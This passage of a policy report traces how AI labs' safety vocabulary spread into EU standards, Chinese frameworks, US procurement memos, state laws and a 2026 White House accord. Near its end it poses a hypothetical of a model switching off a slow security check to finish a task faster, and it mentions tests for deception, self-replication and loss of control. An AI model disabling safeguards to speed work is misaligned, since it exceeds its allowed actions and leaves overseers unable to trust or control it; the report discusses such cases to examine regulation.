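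CEN and CENELEC did not dispute the count in their reply, which the Commission attached to its answer to the European Ombudsman. They had been asked about transparency and confidentiality, and their reply addressed that question. Their rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, for example through a website and a newsletter.

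Preparation may matter more than the number of participants. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said that drafting often starts from an empty page and a call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame." Voting also takes place through national delegations, and large companies can join several. In *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Kroet (2025) gives the corporate share of the national AI committees as 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

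Other groups do hold some important positions. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The campaigners found more people from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei than from other companies, but none of those three coined "responsible scaling". The article does not identify anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is good evidence that the technology industry influences European standards, but weak evidence that frontier labs wrote them.

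The campaigners' deeper objection is that private bodies are making political decisions. The European Ombudsman partly agreed when opening an inquiry in September 2025. *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* says the standards bodies must make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, says the bodies can either settle such questions themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus that may not exist.

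The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced.

### Two Chinese frameworks

Some of the labs' terms have also reached China, more visibly in research than in official texts. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It uses "frontier AI" in its title and, like the American labs' policies, covers misuse and loss of control. It also sets thresholds called "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, while a red line marks a level of risk that developers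 should not tolerate.

An accompanying technical report tested recent models for abilities such as cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception and self-replication. All of these are on the Shevlane list or closely resemble items on it. None of the models crossed a red line, though some crossed yellow ones. The framework also draws on ISO's general approach to risk management, so it combines the labs' vocabulary with the kind of vocabulary JTC 21 inherited.

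China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. This document is closer to official policy. It grades risk by a system's setting, capability and scale of use, without relying on a category of frontier models. A modest model in a power station could therefore rank as a higher risk than a more capable one in a video game.

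The TC260 framework includes several of the same dangers. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. Like the American lists of weapons, the first warning is poor evidence of borrowing. Loss of control is a more distinctive concern, but Chinese researchers have written about it too. The framework also covers harms that SB 53 leaves out, including effects on employment.

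## Lab vocabulary in government procurement

A government can also spread a definition by making it a condition of sale. An agency buying software publishes a solicitation that lists what the product must do and which documents a bidder must supply. A supplier that wants the contract accepts those terms, including any definitions in them.

The terms can also reach companies that never deal with the agency. Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or as part of a larger software package, and the reseller then has to get the required documents from the lab that trained the model. Once the lab has written them, it can give them to all its other customers.

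US federal rules on AI procurement come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article about two companion memos on how agencies use AI, calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures.

### Three memoranda

The first purchasing memo was M-24-18, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). Its strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, two categories from an earlier OMB memo. Whether a system qualified depended on what an agency would use it for, so simple software that helped decide who received benefits could face stricter rules than a leading model that tidied up emails.

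The labs' vocabulary appeared mostly in a section on generative AI that an agency buys for general use. OMB defined this category partly with the term "foundation model". Vendors had to document their red-teaming results, and OMB encouraged agencies to have the testing cover nine kinds of risk. The first was information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of the others were more ordinary, such as invented facts, privacy violations and bias. Agencies could also accept test documents from the U.S. AI Safety Institute as part of the evidence.

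M-24-18 also told agencies to require vendors, where practicable, to disclose serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours. Each agency would decide what counted as serious, but OMB's examples included loss of life and the failure of an agency's mission. A single death could therefore have qualified, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

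The rules on generative AI had little time to have any effect. For most contracts, M-24-18 applied only to solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo. OMB rescinded the memo on 3 April, 11 days after that start date. President Trump had ordered a revision of the memo in January, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

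OMB's replacement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), uses a single category, "high-impact AI", which still depends on how an agency uses a system. OMB dropped the red-teaming documents, the CBRN category and the reference to the AI Safety Institute, but kept much of the testing under plainer names. Agencies must try out proposed products as far as practicable, and contracts must let them keep checking performance with data the vendor has not seen.

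OMB issued the third memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025 to carry out a presidential order against "woke AI". It supplements M-25-22, covers every large language model (LLM) an agency buys, and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

| Term | M-24-18, September 2024 | M-25-22, April 2025 | M-26-04, December 2025 |
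|---|---|---|---|
| Main category | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI | Large language model |
| Foundation model | Part of a definition | "Foundational model", in a footnote | Absent |
| Red-teaming | Vendors of general-use generative AI must document it | Only in a footnote on what the memo excludes | Agencies may ask about it, as a check on bias |
| CBRN risk | Suggested topic for testing | Absent | Absent |
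| Model, system or data cards | One example of a vendor disclosure | Absent | Agencies must request them |
| Acceptable use policy | Absent | Absent | Agencies must request it |
| Truth-seeking, ideological neutrality | Absent | Absent | Required |

None of the three memos bases a duty on the terms "frontier model", "dangerous capability" or "responsible scaling". The labs' safety terms are rarer in these purchasing rules than in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal government uses "covered frontier model" in a voluntary arrangement for early access to new models, which is separate from procurement.

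One reason is that a buyer mostly wants to know whether a product will do a particular job, while the state laws are about harm to people who may never have used the product. Another is that OMB already had definitions from the defense authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy. M-24-18 takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the act for fiscal year 2019 and its definition of "AI system" from a law that Congress passed as part of the act for 2023. Both are broad, and neither ranks models by ability or training compute. OMB added that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify", whereas a frontier definition is meant to exclude almost all systems.

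The defense authorization act for 2026 comes closer to the labs' vocabulary. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including artificial general intelligence, the labs' usual term for AI that matches people at most mental tasks. But the committee's job is planning, and companies don't have to meet any definition of the term to sell software to the military.

The same split exists within California's government. SB 53 uses the term "frontier model", but the state's 2024 guidelines for buying generative AI use other categories. Bidders must disclose whether a product contains generative AI, and state staff then assess the risk based on how they plan to use it. The attorney general can therefore treat a lab as a "large frontier developer" while the state's purchasing staff treat it as an ordinary software vendor.

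### Model cards and system cards

The main exception is the "model card", which began at a lab and is now one of the documents every federal buyer of an LLM must request.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, explaining what the model was for, how they had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Results for each group matter because an average can hide a serious failure. If a model is right for 95% of 900 people in one group and 55% of 100 people in another, its overall accuracy is still 91%. The paper included sample cards for a model that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored online comments for toxicity.

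AI labs adopted the model card and expanded what it covered. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019 and a much longer "system card" for GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta had already used "system card" in 2022 for documents explaining how products such as Instagram rank posts. The word "system" indicates that the document covers the filters and other safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. GPT-4's card reported ARC Evals' tests of whether the model could copy itself, a risk that simpler models such as smile detectors don't pose. Anthropic switched from "model card" to "system card" in 2025, and its card for Claude Opus 4 was more than 100 pages long.

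M-24-18 mentioned cards only as an example of vendor disclosures for which agencies might share templates. Under M-26-04, agencies "must request" four things from anyone offering an LLM: an acceptable use policy, "Model, System, and/or Data Cards", resources such as tutorials for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the new principles.

Because the wording is "and/or", one card is enough, and OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three types. OMB describes what cards often contain, such as a summary of the training process, known risks and test scores, but requires none of it. A lab could submit a card that leaves out its tests for help with biological weapons. The agency must obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies with the memo, but compliance concerns political bias rather than dangerous capabilities.

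The model card has served three purposes in six years. Mitchell and her colleagues designed it in 2019 to expose unequal treatment, the labs used it to report on dangerous capabilities, and OMB now wants it as evidence that a model is politically neutral. The lab term that has done best in procurement came from researchers who worked on fairness rather than frontier risks.

A card can carry more legal weight when a buyer requests it than when a lab only publishes it. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. That wording could also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment. If a false card cost the government $10 million,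 the lab could owe $30 million plus penalties, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The government would have to prove that the lab knew the card was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth.

Any of these may be hard to show when the lab does most of the testing. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending a contract.

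### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

The principles that the cards now help to check came from politics. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images, apparently Google's Gemini, which caused a public row over such images in early 2024.

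The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles", which M-26-04 quotes. The first, "truth-seeking", requires LLMs to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

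"Truth-seeking" also has some history at an AI lab. Elon Musk said in April 2023 that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and he founded xAI that year. The White House may have picked up the phrase from him, but the phrase is so common that the shared wording is only weak evidence of that.

The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor could therefore argue that a model with a political slant complies if the user can see the instructions that produce the slant.

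The president's order set these principles, but checking them takes methods that labs and researchers already use, and much of the vocabulary comes from the labs. For an LLM that needs closer examination, M-26-04 suggests asking the vendor for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compare the length and quality of the two answers. Anthropic had published a test of this kind a month before the memo, but paired prompts are an older research technique, so OMB may have taken the idea from elsewhere. The memo also mentions red teaming, but only as protection against biased outputs.

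Under M-26-04, agencies may also ask whether a vendor changed its model to satisfy the rules of any government besides the federal one. OMB probably had the European Union in mind, but the wording also covers California's rules. A lab that altered a model because of a state law might have to explain the change to a federal buyer.

### "Any lawful use"

The acceptable use policy, the first document on OMB's list, lets a lab define which uses of its product are appropriate. The term is much older than today's labs. In the early 1990s the US National Science Foundation had a policy of this name that barred most commercial traffic from the internet backbone it funded. The government set those limits as the supplier, but in 2026 it was the customer, and the Pentagon refused to accept a lab's limits.

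Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of its Claude models, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following sequence from the later court opinion:

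- **January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, directed it to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk".
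- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

"Any lawful use" makes the law the only limit, so the two sides disagreed only about lawful uses that Anthropic would not allow. There may be many of these. For example, federal agencies can buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers, and Anthropic argued that a capable model could combine such records into profiles of people on a huge scale. One of the main American limits on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. Anthropic's contract terms covered a risk that SB 53 does not, because the state law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

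The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not the management of a software company, and a commander would not want to find out during an operation that a supplier objects to the mission. Buyers of trucks and radios normally decide how to use them. Unlike a truck's maker, though, a model's maker may know better than the buyer where the product fails. That is a good argument for restricting autonomous weapons, but it is less relevant to surveillance.

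In March, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed a standard AI clause similar to the Pentagon's. The clause would give the government a license to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and bar the system from refusing tasks because of the vendor's discretionary policies. It would also add the two Unbiased AI Principles to the contract. A civilian agency using the clause would have to request a lab's acceptable use policy, as M-26-04 requires, and then sign a contract that overrode much of it.

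Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her order, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not order other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

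On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on government supply chain security. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems, by its staff or by contractors, as a national security risk.

In an ordinary purchase, a supplier that rejects the buyer's definition gives up one contract. Under the designation that the appeals court upheld, Anthropic also loses the business of defense contractors that would have used Claude for Pentagon work, even those that had no objection to its terms. A smaller lab that depended on such customers might decide against an acceptable use policy that the Pentagon disliked.

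Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

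## Who wrote the definitions, and by what routes they travelled

The Pentagon wrote the phrase "any lawful use" itself and had the buying power to insist on it. Few other definitions have such a clear author, because several people or organizations worked on most of them. A company that drafts a text has more influence over it than one that comments on a draft or later hires one of its authors.

### From a pledge to an executive order

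On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to red-team new models, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. They intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House said it was working on an executive order.

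President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months later. Its reporting section, which is separate from its definition of a dual-use foundation model, is the best evidence that officials worked from the commitments. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on a short list of dangers that closely follows the one in the commitments.

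| What the companies promised to test for, July 2023 | What they had to report on, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons |
| Help with finding and exploiting software flaws | Kept |
| Use of tools, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" |
| Self-replication | Kept |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Not on this list, though the order covers discrimination elsewhere |

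The order required companies to give the government the results of the tests they had promised to run. It is hard to say who chose which dangers to test for, because officials negotiated the commitments with the companies. The idea of testing for self-replication probably came from the labs and their testers, since ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for it a few months before the commitments.

### From a working group to SB 53

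After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. None of them worked for a leading lab, although Li had co-founded an AI start-up and had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025, and State Senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

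*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the legislature adopted only some of them. The committee prepared the analysis for a hearing on 11 September, shortly before the bill passed.

| Working group's advice | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks and safeguards | Adopted |
| Require developers to report incidents and let others do so voluntarily | Adopted |
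| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law | Partly adopted; contractors lost protection in late amendments |
| Have outsiders evaluate safety | Companies describe their use of outsiders; legislators removed audits planned from 2030 |
| Be wary of thresholds based on a developer's size | Not followed; the heavier duties depend on revenue |
| Provide a way to update thresholds and replace the measures themselves | Weakly adopted, through yearly recommendations to the legislature |

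The group also advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. The committee presents SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a response to that advice. But the definition's list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control matches the Biden order's, so the group's report seems to have supplied the justification more than the wording.

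### From one legislature to another

New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 both drew on SB 1047, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

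New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill as a condition of signing it, and legislators then pass those changes as a "chapter amendment". Governor Kathy Hochul used this procedure for the amendments of March 2026, which replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. California's wording influenced New York's law twice, first through a bill that Newsom had vetoed and then through the statute that followed it.

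When states copy each other's definitions, companies don't have to follow several different sets. Anyone who won a change in California may also get it in New York or Illinois without asking. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint recommends extending this process to Congress through "reverse federalism", in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

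### People who changed jobs

Jade Leung helped write the July 2023 paper that defined "frontier AI" while working at OpenAI, and then joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute as its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. The US institute wrote the drafts of NIST AI 800-1, which cite the labs' policies. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic.

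The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53 lists several more job moves in its author notes. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' incident reports.

These moves help explain how officials on two continents came to use the same vocabulary so quickly, but they are weak evidence that a lab controlled any particular definition. Cuéllar joined Anthropic after the working group had finished its report, and people with the technical knowledge to write these rules have few places to work besides labs, governments and a small number of institutes. Still, officials who might want a job at a lab have a reason not to antagonize one.

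### Lobbying over the wording

OpenAI's approaches to the EU are the best-documented case of a lab trying to change a legal category. Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained documents about them from the European Commission and reported on them in June 2023. In 2022, some EU legislators wanted to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would have imposed strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June of that year to express their concern, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

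The European Parliament's text of June 2023 gave "foundation models" a separate, lighter set of duties rather than treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI told TIME it supported this approach. The company got most of what it wanted on this point, but perhaps not because it had asked. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and the Commission's original proposal already sorted systems by their use.

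In California, Anthropic had a more visible effect. In July 2024 it told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. The next month they dropped a proposed state agency, limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models.

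Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. The company wrote that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

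The committee says legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold for large developers, which have heavier duties, from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

The record does not show which labs, if any, asked for these changes. Anthropic is the only leading lab among the bill's registered supporters. No leading lab is among its opponents, which are mostly trade associations. The associations did not get everything they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. They quoted the working group's warning about developer-size thresholds and argued that small companies could build dangerous models too. The legislature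 kept the revenue test and did not add the 60-day period.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The clearest recent example of a government adopting a text drafted by a company is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner, then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives.

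Stan notes that Politico's sources also described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, but two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they fit what Zuckerberg said in public. He told reporters on the day of the signing that the industry leaders had drafted the principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

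Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which they had agreed to at a White House lunch. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes:

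- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

This structure resembles the one American public companies use for their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. The AI safety vocabulary appears in the stated purpose of the controls, which is to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, as quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

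Researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a model's goals and behavior match what people intend. SB 53 does not define or rely on the term, and the EU AI Act uses it without defining it. An auditor would need to know whose intentions count. Suppose a user tells a model to finish a task quickly, and it switches off a slow security check to save time. One company might call this misalignment, while another might call it an ordinary error or blame the instruction. The accord does not appear to settle such cases or define "frontier model" or "independent".

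The accord also lacked dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

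| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic internal standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

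The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

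The accord could still gain legal force indirectly. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If all six settled on a definition of alignment, it could count among the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 requires large developers to address. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

Companies wrote the accord, but not all of it is narrow. It covers unauthorized access to computers even when it causes no harm, which SB 53's reporting rule usually does not. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents, Mascellino notes, so the signatories could hardly have left them out.

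Smaller companies had less chance to influence federal policy. The White House met the leading labs in early August to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

President Trump chose one of the accord's terms himself. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the accord uses it broadly to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). No lab appears to have requested the change.

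### What 17 experts thought about capture

Political scientists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, examined whether this was happening in American AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and whether and how those companies were seeking capture.

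The experts worried most about three outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. A law that covered weapons but neglected discrimination could be an example of the last. The interviewees most often mentioned these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or deciding which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
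| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as influence through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The Joint Commitment shows how several of these channels can work together. Zuckerberg's draft set the agenda for the lunch, and Trump defended self-policing partly by saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". If a government believes only the companies understand their products, it will tend to let them define the risks too.

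The counts reflect experts' perceptions, so 15 mentions of agenda-setting do not mean that companies set the agenda in 15 cases. The sample of 17 is too small to rank the less common channels with confidence, and the interviews predate SB 53 and the accord. They are more useful for deciding where to look for influence than for showing that a particular definition resulted from capture.

### Texts that the labs fought or did not write

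Advocacy groups sponsored both California bills. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organization that promotes it and often helps draft it. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, together with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. None of these groups is a lab, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised the lab xAI.

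SB 1047 is the strongest evidence that coining a term does not give a lab control over the law that uses it. The bill adopted much of the labs' approach, including written safety protocols and tests for dangerous abilities, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. They objected to turning their voluntary practices into duties that a state could enforce. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the New York Assembly, became the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

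Labs also sign texts that others drafted. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted them. But negotiations took about two months, so the companies had time to ask for changes to the wording before signing.

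## Did the authors of the definitions decide which risks could be regulated?

Some critics of the labs go further than saying that companies influenced particular rules. They argue that the people who defined "frontier model" and "dangerous capabilities" also settled which harms governments would act against. The argument has four premises:

1. Labs and their close collaborators wrote the key definitions.
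2. The laws kept those authors' list of risks, and regulated the same thing they had focused on, the model and its training run.
3. Harms outside the list therefore received weaker rules.
4. Authorship caused this, more than evidence, politics or ease of drafting did.

The conclusion needs all four, and each could be true in one country and false in another.

### A small circle of authors

The claim that the definitions came from labs and their collaborators is mostly false if only lab staff are counted. Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" and OpenAI staff helped define "frontier AI", but the 10^26 threshold most likely reached the White House through RAND, and EU legislators wrote their own categories.

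The claim is more plausible if it includes everyone who helped shape the rules. CSIS attributes the similarity of frontier AI rules across jurisdictions to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on one text after another. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and, soon after it was vetoed, began chairing a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. Some advocacy groups active on both sides of the Atlantic had the same philanthropic funders.

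But these people did not all agree with the labs. Bengio backed SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that a small community of experts, in which the labs were prominent, wrote most of the definitions.

### Shared duties, different lists of risks

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic had written for legislators. Under all nine, developers are to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. The risks covered vary much more. Every state bill covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

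In Europe, the AI labs' list of risks spread less well than their procedures, which suggests that the labs did not decide which risks to regulate there. In the United States the list spread nearly as well as the procedures, although legislators did not simply copy any one company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's framework, which concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. SB 53 also covers nuclear weapons and loss of control.

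Meta's framework also requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". Like California's requirement of a single incident, this condition leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as the harm from a biased hiring tool.

The laws followed the definitions more closely in what they regulate than in which risks they cover. The state frontier laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models all place duties on a model's developer and use training compute to identify the most important models. These rules apply to a model in the same way whether it helps students with homework or decides who gets an apartment. Most of the EU's AI Act, however, regulates systems by their use, so it does distinguish between these cases. The second premise is therefore largely true of the American frontier laws but only half true of the European one.

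### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado passed the best-known American AI law that did not rely on the labs' vocabulary. Its 2024 act regulated "high-risk" AI systems in order to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and legislators modeled it partly on the EU AI Act, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Both developers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) would have owed a duty of reasonable care, and the act also required yearly impact assessments. It never took effect:

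- **28 August 2025:** Governor Jared Polis postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, after legislators failed to agree on amendments. Polis was worried about the cost to businesses and to state and local government.
- **9 April 2026:** Elon Musk's lab xAI sued to block the law.
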